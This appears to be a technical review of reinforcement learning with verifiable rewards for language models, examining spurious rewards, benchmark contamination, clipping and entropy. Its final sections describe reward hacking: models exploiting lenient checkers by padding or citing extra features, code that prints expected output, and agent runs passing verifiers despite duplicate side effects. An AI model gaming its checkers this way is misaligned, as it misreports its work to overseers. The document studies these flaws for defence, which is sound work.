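The untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts. The one that put "Lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text, before the question gave the highest score of the five. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, presents this as a gain of 19.4 points without training.

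| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 | Responses the checker could read | Right, among readable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66.2% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

The last column divides the score by the readable share, on the assumption that unreadable responses count as wrong.

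Random rewards took the model to 70.8% and true rewards to 78.5%. If the baseline is the score with the placeholder prompt instead of the default one, random rewards add only 2 points, while true rewards still add almost 10. Liu and colleagues got nearly the same baseline, 69.0%, using the bare question. Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment and also found that the trained model mostly just matched what the untrained one could do without a template. Choosing the best of several prompts on the test questions raises the baseline a little, but by far less than 19 points.

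Better formatting explains some of the gain, though probably not most of it. With the default prompt, the checker couldn't read 21.1% of responses. If those were right as often as the readable ones, making them all readable would add 13.2 points, close to the 13.8 that the format reward added. The contribution is likely smaller, because a response that repeats itself until it runs out of space has no answer to read. The placeholder prompt also suggests that formatting was not the main cause. It made only 5% more of the responses readable, which would add about 3 points at the default prompt's accuracy. The other 16 points of its gain came from a higher share of right answers among the readable responses.

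The meaningless text in the prompt changed how the model worked, and training on random rewards may have changed it in a similar way. This explanation doesn't show why the training improved the model, but it makes the improvement less surprising, because a change that meaningless text can produce may not need much guidance from a reward.

### Evidence that the model had seen the answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems. Given only the first 40% of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then solved it.

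| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions | Llama3.1-8B, exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only 60% of the text, while Llama answered 2.4%. Qwen's score was higher than the 49.4% it got on the complete problems with the default prompt. The gap between the two models is hard to explain without contamination, meaning that the benchmark was in Qwen's training data.

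The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams have the same format and 30 questions each, but only the 2025 exam came out after the models. On the 2024 exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, the rewards other than the true one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A useful habit such as code reasoning would presumably help on both exams, so the difference favours memory as the explanation. However, a gain of 10.2 points is only about three questions, and the two exams may differ in how well they suit the model.

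Contamination can involve more than memorised answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in common benchmark questions change, even though a memorised answer would then be wrong. But when they retold the questions with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised methods for familiar questions, in which case its code reasoning would itself be partly memory.

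To test the effect of rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Rewards for correct answers steadily improved the model beyond what it could reach before training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

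The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being new. It tests long, exact arithmetic instead of problems stated in words, so a change in how the model approaches a problem may help much less. The researchers also changed the training problems along with the test. A better comparison would use new problems in the style of MATH-500, on which the default prompt lowers the model's score by as many points as it does on the originals.

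On MATH-500, responses from before and after training shared more wording than on RandomCalculation, and the trained model's token probabilities stayed closer to the original ones. We would expect this if training uncovered stored solutions, but it could also happen if the model kept its usual methods and made fewer mistakes in using them.

### Looking for memory inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers in the network's activations. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect labels, perplexity fell on the right answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text, so the model was getting better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, perplexity rose on both.

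They then replaced the untrained model's activations at one layer with the trained model's and checked whether the answer became correct. Replacing the activations of feed-forward blocks restored many correct answers up to layer 20, but far fewer from layer 21 onwards. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They report that they could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated benchmarks by scaling the inputs to certain neurons in these layers.

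The main difficulty is that the study counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model got right because of code reasoning or a more readable answer would also count, so the method partly assumes its conclusion. Llama is also a weak control, because spurious rewards hardly improved it and there was little gain to restore. A better control would be Qwen trained with true rewards on new problems, which would show whether the same layers matter when a model improves without memorised answers.

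Yan and colleagues treat Minerva as contaminated, partly because its score changed so much under spurious rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's questions. Either Minerva's answers leaked in a form that this test misses, or spurious rewards can produce large gains without leaked questions.

Results on LiveMathBench give some evidence that memorisation was not the only cause. Training on spurious rewards slightly raised the score on this clean benchmark, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. The same effect should also raise scores on MATH-500, but the memorisation probe cannot distinguish it from recall there.

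### Is clipping necessary?

Shao and colleagues' own evidence that clipping caused the gain comes from the three controls in the previous section, which removed clipping's effect and did not reproduce the gain. When they repeated the runs with several seeds for 200 steps, the clipped runs improved consistently. The unclipped runs did not improve on average, although some runs with the clipping term deleted reached high accuracy. So the gain can occur without clipping, though clipping may make it more likely.

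Two of the controls changed the number of updates as well as the clipping. They made one update per batch instead of eight, a difference Shao and colleagues acknowledge. If a training step means one batch in every run, 650 steps without clipping contain as many updates as about 81 steps with it. The random-reward runs drifted for a while before they improved, so these controls may have ended too early to show a gain.

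The run with a pass probability of 0.001 is hard to explain by clipping, because it eventually gained about as much as the others. In that run, a batch of 64 prompts has on average about one group that contains a pass, and about three-quarters of the batches would have at most one group with any signal. That leaves little for clipping to act on, unless the optimiser's memory of past gradients keeps moving the policy between updates.

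Chen and colleagues, whose *Exploration vs Exploitation* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, reject the clipping explanation outright. Their case rests on the two figures in the previous section, the clip fraction of about 0.1% and the bound of one-seventeenth on clipping's share of the update. They define the correction made by the upper limit as

$$C=\sum_{t:\;w_t>1+\varepsilon}\big(1+\varepsilon-w_t\big)\,A$$

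where *w* is a token's probability ratio and *A* the response's advantage. Chen and colleagues then bound the average of |*C*|, its size without regard to sign.

A small bound on the push from clipping doesn't rule out a large effect, because small pushes in a constant direction add up. By the previous section's estimate, a push as large as the bound allows would add up to more than the raw updates after about 289 updates, and a 300-step run with eight updates per batch makes 2,400 updates. But the true push could be far below the bound, so this estimate doesn't establish that clipping matters.

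Another problem is that the formula measures the size of the correction rather than its effect on the gradient, which is what changes the policy. For a token with a ratio of 1.21 and an advantage of +1, clipping reduces the term from 1.21 to 1.20, a change of less than 1%, but it reduces that token's gradient to zero. The share of tokens affected is therefore a better guide, and even 0.1% may matter if those tokens have large gradients.

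Their results on entropy are more persuasive. An earlier formula by other researchers estimates how one update changes the entropy *H* of the policy:

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

The formula predicts that entropy falls when likely responses get higher advantages than unlikely ones. Random rewards don't depend on how likely a response is, so the formula predicts no change. Chen and colleagues point out that it leaves out clipping and higher-order effects, so it doesn't predict either the fall in entropy with clipping or the rise without it. Clipping makes the policy more concentrated, but that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain. Some unclipped runs also improved, including the run on a distilled Llama model that later became unstable.

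Studies also disagree about how reliably the gain appears when clipping is left on. In GRPO runs by Oertell and colleagues, performance rose with some seeds and fell with others. They associate the original result with particular settings, such as using a chat template with a Qwen base model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

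### Strong models and lucky runs

Chen and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on the model's strength. A random reward sometimes reinforces a wrong response. A stronger model gives fewer wrong responses, so random rewards should do it less harm. They report gains in Qwen-Math, QwQ and Llama models, and argue that contamination of the Qwen mathematics models can't be the whole explanation.

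The argument may explain why random rewards do less harm to strong models, but not why those models improve, since coin flips also penalise more right responses when the model is stronger. The range of models is also narrower than it sounds, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen-Math. A distilled model, which learned from another model's solutions, may have picked up benchmark problems from them.

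Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it was trained on. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data. Each version generated a set of responses to synthetic grade-school problems. The researchers then trained both versions on each set 16 times, for 500 updates each time, with identical random rewards.

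| Source of responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-trained version gained more from the same responses and rewards. Both versions had the same number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference. The problems were newly generated, so the model can't have seen their answers. Models can therefore improve under random rewards without a leaked benchmark, although leakage may still be a cause in Qwen's case.

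The best results make the effect look larger than it is because they are the highest of 16 runs. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points while the average gain was 4.5, so most runs must have changed little or got worse. The average can also rise without a consistent push towards better answers, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. As a hypothetical example, if random updates took half the runs to 5% and the other half to 50%, the average would rise 14 points to 27.5%, even though scores were as likely to fall as to rise.

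The same asymmetry may have helped Qwen. With the default prompt, it started about 19 points below its score with another prompt, so a random change in behaviour could improve its accuracy a lot. This might also explain why Shao and colleagues saw accuracy drift at first and then stay high once it had risen. Random updates move a policy less as it becomes more confident, so a run that reaches a good, confident state may stay there. Clipping would contribute by making the policy more confident. This is speculative, but it would explain why unclipped runs improve only sometimes.

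In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and did 32 runs in each of two conditions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a later mid-trained version of the model went from 20.5% accuracy on real problems to as high as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the training prompts contained no problems, the gains in the best runs can't have come from learning to solve particular ones. Training must have changed how the model responds to the instruction, much as a better prompt would.

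Mao and colleagues explain the results through "reachability", the performance that further training can get out of a model within a given budget. They found that reachability differs between versions with the same current score, such as two that both scored 3.5% but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards. This measurement is useful, but it is better at identifying which models improve than at explaining why. It does suggest that some low-scoring models have abilities they have not learned to use reliably.

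### Which explanations are compatible?

These explanations conflict less than the papers suggest. Memory, code reasoning and recovery from a poor prompt concern what the model already had, and clipping and random drift are ways that training on uninformative rewards could have brought it out. A model could have memorised the problems and learned to solve them in code, failed to use either under the default prompt, and recovered both through random updates that clipping made more consistent.

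These explanations conflict only when one is treated as the sole cause or a necessary one. Wu and colleagues' view that spurious gains reflect only memory is hard to reconcile with the results on synthetic OLMo problems, and the claim that clipping is necessary doesn't fit the unclipped runs that improved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the best-supported conclusion is that most of the 21.4 points come from recovery from a poor prompt, since placeholder text alone gives 19.4. Memory is a likely reason the recovered score is so high, while the contribution of clipping is the least certain.

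One experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would make two copies of an open model whose training data they know, adding a set of solved problems to the training data of one. They would then train both copies on random rewards, with and without clipping, using the same number of updates and at least 16 seeds. They would test each model on the added problems and on versions of those problems with new numbers, and compare it with the untrained model under its best prompt.

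| Main cause of the gain | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Memory | The copy that saw the problems gains on them, but not on the versions with new numbers |
| A habit strengthened by clipping | Both copies gain on both sets, and the average gain disappears without clipping |
| Recovery from a poor prompt | Both copies gain on both sets, but hardly improve on the best prompt |
| Random drift from a low start | Runs differ widely, and the average gain remains without clipping |

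Several causes could operate together, in which case the design would measure how much each contributes. As a first step that requires no further training, researchers could test the existing random-reward checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 problems with changed numbers, using both the default prompt and the bare question.

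## Does clipping still distort training when the reward is correct?

Clipping still treats likely and unlikely tokens differently when the reward is correct, but its effect is now combined with a real signal from the reward. A token that leads to right answers gets mostly positive advantages, so the upper clipping limit affects it more than the lower one. Unlikely tokens reach the upper limit soonest.

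### A rare method that works

Suppose a policy starts every solution by choosing one of three methods, and each choice is a single token. It hasn't learned which method suits which problem, so it uses the same probabilities on all ten problems of a benchmark.

| Method | Problems it solves | Probability before training | Upper limit in one batch | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
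| A | Six | 0.85 | None | 0.95 |
| B | Three others | 0.13 | 0.156 | 0.049 |
| C | The last one | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.001 |

On the last problem, only 15% of groups of eight rollouts include method C. When C appears once, its pass gets the largest possible advantage, but the upper limit of 0.024 keeps C's gain from that batch very small. Even if every batch contained a success, C would need about 18 batches to reach a probability of one half.

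On the problems that A solves, nothing stops the updates from raising A's probability. This lowers the probabilities of B and C, because the probabilities sum to 1. The lower limit doesn't prevent this, because the clipping rule checks only the ratio of the sampled token.

With the final probabilities in the table, pass@1 rises from 55.1% to 58.5%, while pass@100 falls from 98.7% to 90.8%. Nearly all of the drop in pass@100 comes from the last problem. An optimiser without clipping would also favour A, which passes most often, so clipping can only be part of the cause, and experiments are needed to measure how large a part.

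### Raising the upper limit

The first widely used remedy came from *DAPO* (2025), which found that entropy fell quickly under ordinary GRPO, until some groups contained nearly identical responses. The tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. It left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening that limit would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

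The difference between clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28 compounds over batches. A token that reaches the limit in each of ten batches becomes about 6 times as likely with a limit of 0.2 and about 12 times as likely with 0.28.

Clip-Higher kept entropy up, but its measured effect on accuracy was modest. DAPO added its techniques one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, and together they raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher accounted for 2 of those 20 points, while replacing prompts on which every rollout passed or every rollout failed accounted for 8. Two points on a 30-question exam are less than one question, and the order in which techniques were added may have affected each one's share. DAPO's overall success is therefore weak evidence for its clip setting.

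### A controlled comparison

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) changed only the clip settings between runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems, with four updates per batch. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem.

| Clip setting | Entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
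|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Both limits at 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit at 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit at 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit at 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Loosening the upper clipping limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower limit reduced it slightly. Park and colleagues found effects in the same directions with random rewards.

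Entropy fell even without clipping, to about a fifth of its starting value, compared with a twentieth under the default clipping limits. A run with one update per batch, so that clipping never applied, ended with an entropy of 0.118, also well below the starting value. Clipping therefore makes the loss of entropy worse but is not its only cause.

Jin and colleagues trace most of the drop in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. The policy samples likely tokens more often, so these tokens receive more of the positive updates and become even more likely. Entropy fell to 0.015 when the team trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, and rose to 0.884 when they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages.

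Another of their runs shows that the effect of removing gradients depends on which ones are removed. Removing the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages left entropy at 0.058, about three times the default result. The upper clipping limit also removes gradients of tokens with positive advantages, but mostly those of unlikely tokens, which would have spread the policy's probability over more options.

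Changing the clipping limits affected accuracy much less than entropy. Compared with the default, the higher upper limit lowered average pass@1 by 1 point and raised average pass@64 by 2.5 points. Pass@64 rose by 8.5 points on Minerva and 3.4 on MATH-500, but the model trained with the higher limit solved one fewer problem on each of the two AIME exams. Removing clipping changed both averages by less than a point. For this model and number of updates, the default limits seem to have done little harm to accuracy on a single try, and perhaps lowered it by a few points when the model got many tries.

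A model can also improve without losing entropy. When Jin and colleagues added a bonus that held entropy near its starting level, pass@1 reached 45.4%, slightly above the default. Clip-Cov, which limits updates on tokens whose probability and advantage are both high relative to the average, had the best pass@64 in the comparison, 75.8%, and the same pass@1 as the default.

### Does the best limit depend on the model?

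Developers often copy DAPO's upper clipping limit of 0.28, but the best value may vary between models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested limits from 0.2 to 0.32 on two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model improved as the limit rose and did best at 0.32, the highest value tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28. The paper describes the smaller model's trend as an apparent "scaling law", but results from two sizes can't show how the best limit changes with size.

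The starting model may matter more. On the base versions of the same models, a higher clipping limit hardly affected entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Yet Jin and colleagues saw a large effect on the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also a base model. The studies used different models and training settings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also looked at which words clipping affected. With the upper limit at 0.2, clipping often affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to begin a new step of reasoning. At 0.28, it happened less often and mainly affected common words such as "is" and "the". Clipping connectives could plausibly restrict the search for new methods, but this finding doesn't show that the lost connectives would have led to right answers.

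A developer can check whether a run needs a higher limit by plotting entropy beside the average probability of the tokens that the upper limit clips. If entropy is falling and those tokens are mostly unlikely, a short run with a higher limit is worthwhile. If entropy rises without accuracy improving, the limit may already be too loose. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs, found that an adaptive entropy bonus also slowed the fall in entropy, though the bonus adds another sensitive setting.

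### Does RLVR widen what a model can do?

Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones when both get many tries, as described in the first section. Clipping could cause this by keeping the probability of rare methods low, but other results from the same study suggest that clipping explains little of the effect. The researchers trained models with six algorithms, including DAPO, and subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, which they treat as the best that training could achieve. On problems like those used in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six algorithms. Pass@256 also differed only slightly between algorithms.

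They then tested whether low entropy explained the trained model's lower pass@k. They raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choices more varied, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Training had evidently changed which solutions the model was most likely to produce, as well as how concentrated its choices were.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* offers an explanation that doesn't involve clipping. If correct solutions are rare, the policy may settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears in its rollouts. The losses should then occur mainly on problems at the edge of the base model's ability. In the invented example, 85% of groups on the last problem contain no success and give no signal, while training on the other nine problems keeps making method C less likely.

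The case for widening rests partly on an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training only on prompts with no observed success raised pass@256. Training only on prompts with more successes could lower it, and the decline grew with the number of successes. The choice of training prompts may therefore affect coverage more than the clip setting does.

In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, ordinary GRPO raised pass@64 on AIME 2025 from 33.3% to 56.7%, a gain of seven questions, but lowered it on MATH-500 from 95.6% to 90.8%. Luck may explain part of the AIME gain, as with the newly solved problems in the first section.

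Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 training checkpoints. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. That is a reasonable reading of the initial 94.5%, but the rise to 96.9% is, if anything, evidence that training slightly widened the range of problems the model could solve.

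The other evidence for sharpening comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's activations. Their scores barely changed during the model's training, staying between 0.798 and 0.840 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones using activations at the final answer token (0.93), but hardly at all using activations at the reasoning steps. These results would fit a model that mainly learned to state its answers differently, although simple probes can miss changes in reasoning.

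The strong claim that RLVR adds no solutions the base model lacked is now hard to defend. But the measured additions are small, and after ordinary training a model often loses more solvable problems than it gains. The pass@k test can detect larger improvements. When Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's solutions, it stayed well above its base model at every number of tries.

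### Why wrong answers can grow longer

GRPO's objective also divides each response's contribution by its length. If a failing response has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 when the response has 100 tokens and 0.00058 when it has 1,000. Passing responses likewise get a larger reward per token when they are short. Liu and colleagues, whose template experiments appear in the second section, conclude that this favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Dividing by length may therefore explain part of the growth in response length during DeepSeek's R1-Zero training, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning.

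Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length and by the group's standard deviation. In the Dr. GRPO runs, this stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. This change added 1 point on AIME 2024. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the group's total tokens helped base models, but that averaging within each response first usually worked better for models that already followed instructions.

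To detect the bias, a developer can log the average lengths of right and wrong responses separately on a fixed set of prompts. Wrong responses that keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat suggest the bias is present. The overall average length is less informative because responses to hard problems tend to be both longer and more often wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when length rises but accuracy doesn't.

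### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight for large groups. If the policy solves a prompt with probability *p*, a small improvement on it counts in proportion to

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

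The weight is 2 at *p* = 0.5 and about 10 at *p* = 0.01 or 0.99. Without the division, it is 1 for every *p*. Both versions are highest when the model solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to prompts the model nearly always passes or fails, but each of them still contributes less to the update than an evenly split prompt. In a group of eight with four passes, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8. With one pass or seven, they add up to 5.3. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75, so the division raises the lopsided group's total from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

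Small groups also introduce an error in the opposite direction. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that only groups with both passes and failures affect training, and that this selection distorts the estimated advantages. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, the large-group formula would give a correct response an advantage of 9.95, but the only pass in a group of eight gets 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it.

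Whether the extra weight does harm depends on how hard the problems are. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all responses soon passed and the standard deviation became tiny, but made little difference on hard ones. It is useful to group prompts by their number of passes and log how much each group contributes to the gradient. If prompts with seven passes out of eight contribute a large share while accuracy has stopped improving, the division is probably wasting updates.

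### When token weights destabilise training

Clipping can also make training less stable, although its purpose is the opposite. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, a paper for the ICML conference, use the term "objective-level hacking" for this. The problem lies in how much weight the optimiser gives each token, so it can occur even with a perfect checker. If *X* is a token's normal contribution to the objective *J* and φ is the weight a training rule gives it, the policy actually optimises

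$$J'(\theta)=J(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,t}(\varphi_{i,t}-1)\,X_{i,t}\Big]$$

φ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 for any other token. If the extra term consistently points in some direction, training can move the model in that direction.

Dong and colleagues studied this in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two programs give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. The team divided each token's probability in the training program by its probability in the generating program, and measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of that ratio over all tokens in a step.

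The 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with upper clipping limits of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.2. After 400 updates, clipping affected 0.13%, 0.28% and 0.35% of tokens respectively, and the mismatch grew faster when clipping was stronger. Clipping whole responses instead of single tokens did not produce this growth, although it affected a far larger share (8.5% to 15.3%).

Those runs show only an association, so the team added a distortion to the stable method. For tokens with a probability below 0.1, they multiplied the weight by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch grew in each case, fastest with the largest factor, and accuracy fell without recovering. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens also made the mismatch grow. Random weights with an average of 1 did not increase the mismatch, so the cause was consistent bias rather than noise.

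This is good evidence that biased token weights can destabilise such a model, but less direct evidence that the bias from clipping does. The effect was much weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model without separate experts. Its mismatch rose only from 0.01059 to 0.01081, compared with a rise from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model over the same number of updates.

The mismatch is the simplest quantity to log. Because it can grow for reasons other than the token weights, Dong and colleagues also track the sum of each token's advantage multiplied by φ − 1, where φ is the token's weight. For clipping, this sum is the negative of the total advantage of the tokens whose gradient is removed. If it keeps drifting in one direction as the mismatch grows, the token weights are a likely cause, and a short run that clips whole responses can test this.

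## How can one tell which of these effects produced a gain?

Several causes can raise a benchmark score in the same way, so researchers need more than one test to tell them apart. Most of the tests take little extra work or compute if researchers plan for them. They can try to fool the checker before training, log a few extra quantities during training, and delay control runs until they know how much of the gain is still unexplained, since each control run may take as much compute as the original run.

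### Attacking the checker before training

Fuzzing means running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs to find bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzes checkers. For each problem with a known answer, Ray creates a set of flawed responses, such as one that states two contradictory answers or a program that prints the expected output instead of computing it. A lenient checker and a stricter one mark every response, and Ray computes error rates from the logged verdicts alone. A response that passes the lenient checker but fails the stricter one points to a bug or an unsettled format rule.

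Ray built common mistakes into three checkers and measured how many wrong responses each accepted.

| Checker | Built-in mistakes | Wrong responses accepted | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number in the text, tolerates near misses | 83.2% | Require a marked final answer |
| Tool calls in JSON, a structured data format | Looks only for the required fields | 86.9% | Check the values in the fields |
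| Code | Runs only the visible tests, counts printed text as a result | 55.7% | Ignore printed text |

The strict versions accepted no wrong responses, but Ray designed them alongside the test cases, so they may still have flaws. The high rates come from bugs that Ray added on purpose, so they show how much damage a few careless lines can do, but not how often real checkers contain such lines.

Ray also ran the cases through existing libraries. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer. This is a defect only if the prompt required a marked answer. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it parsed fewer responses (76 of 100, against 90 for Math-Verify). The library jsonschema also accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it parsed none of them, so the test did not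 measure how well it validates a call. A fuzzing report should therefore give the share of responses parsed alongside the error rate.

In 94 of 100 trials, a search with access only to the reward took at most two tries to find a wrong response that passed the flawed mathematics checker. However, the search chose from a fixed list of response templates, and a language model may rarely write anything like them.

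An agent can do its task and also do something nobody asked for, so checkers for agents need a different kind of attack. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) adds one error by hand to a correct run and inspects the stored data independently before the checker grades the run. The checkers in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. But in six of 48 tasks they passed a run that repeated its last action, which sent a second payment request or queued the same song again. With one added line per task template to count new records, the checkers rejected all six and still accepted the correct runs. When run once after submission, the checker in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, passed all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra form field.

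Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are. A run with a duplicate payment earns the same reward as a correct run, so training wouldn't push a model towards duplicates, but it also wouldn't correct a model that already makes them.

After finding flaws with an attack, the developer has to decide which ones matter. Arunkumar and colleagues measure selection error, the chance that a checker prefers the worse of two responses, with a tie counting as half. A checker that guesses at random scores 0.5. On their task of explaining access decisions, a checker that looked only at the decision scored 0.504, because good and bad explanations all named the right decision. The checker that the policy later exploited by citing extra features scored 0.208. They also record whether a checker overrates or underrates responses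 on average, and do a short pilot run to see how soon every response passes.

Together these measurements predicted the kind of failure better than its severity. The overrating checkers led to padding, random extraction errors weakened the learning signal, and the decision-only checker gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps. In all ten replication runs, training with the exploited checker produced a lower true score than training with the exact reward. The gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs, but its size varied from setup to setup.

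The false-positive rate alone is a poor guide to which checker errors to fix first. In the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, the number of problems on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how accepted errors fared during training, while the false-positive rate explained 12%. So besides testing the checker with generated attacks, a developer should sample the untrained model's responses and look for wrong answers that the model repeats and the checker accepts on many problems.

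A checker that passes all of these tests can still fail later in a run, because the responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. That study involved no reinforcement learning, but the rejection rate could fall in a similar way as a policy improves during training.

### What the training curves can show

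The most useful extra curve is still the score that an oracle (a more trustworthy grader) gives to a sample of the rollouts. A reward that climbs above this score is the sign of gaming described earlier, and a reward below it means the checker is rejecting right answers. But a checker that wrongly passes 5% of responses and wrongly fails another 5% gives the same average as the oracle, so the log should include separate counts of the disagreements in each direction. The curve also doesn't show whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it.

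Oracles are often expensive, so the developer may have to choose which responses to check. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, starting with the passes in groups that had few passes halved the number of oracle labels needed to suppress gaming, across three seeds on LeetCode problems. But if gaming is concentrated in those groups, a sample chosen this way overstates how common it is across the run. To correct for this, the developer should either weight each response by the inverse of its chance of selection or set aside a small random sample for measurement.

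A second curve should track the share of responses from which the checker extracts an answer. It shows when better formatting may be raising the score, but not when the checker extracts an answer and then rejects it.

The clip fraction rules out clipping bias only when it is exactly zero. Entropy is even harder to interpret because it falls when clipping concentrates the policy, when the policy settles on an exploit, and when the model becomes more confident in correct answers. Together, the two measurements can justify a control run without clipping, but they can't replace it.

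Logging the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward is also useful, because a reward stuck near 1 may look like success when training has stopped.

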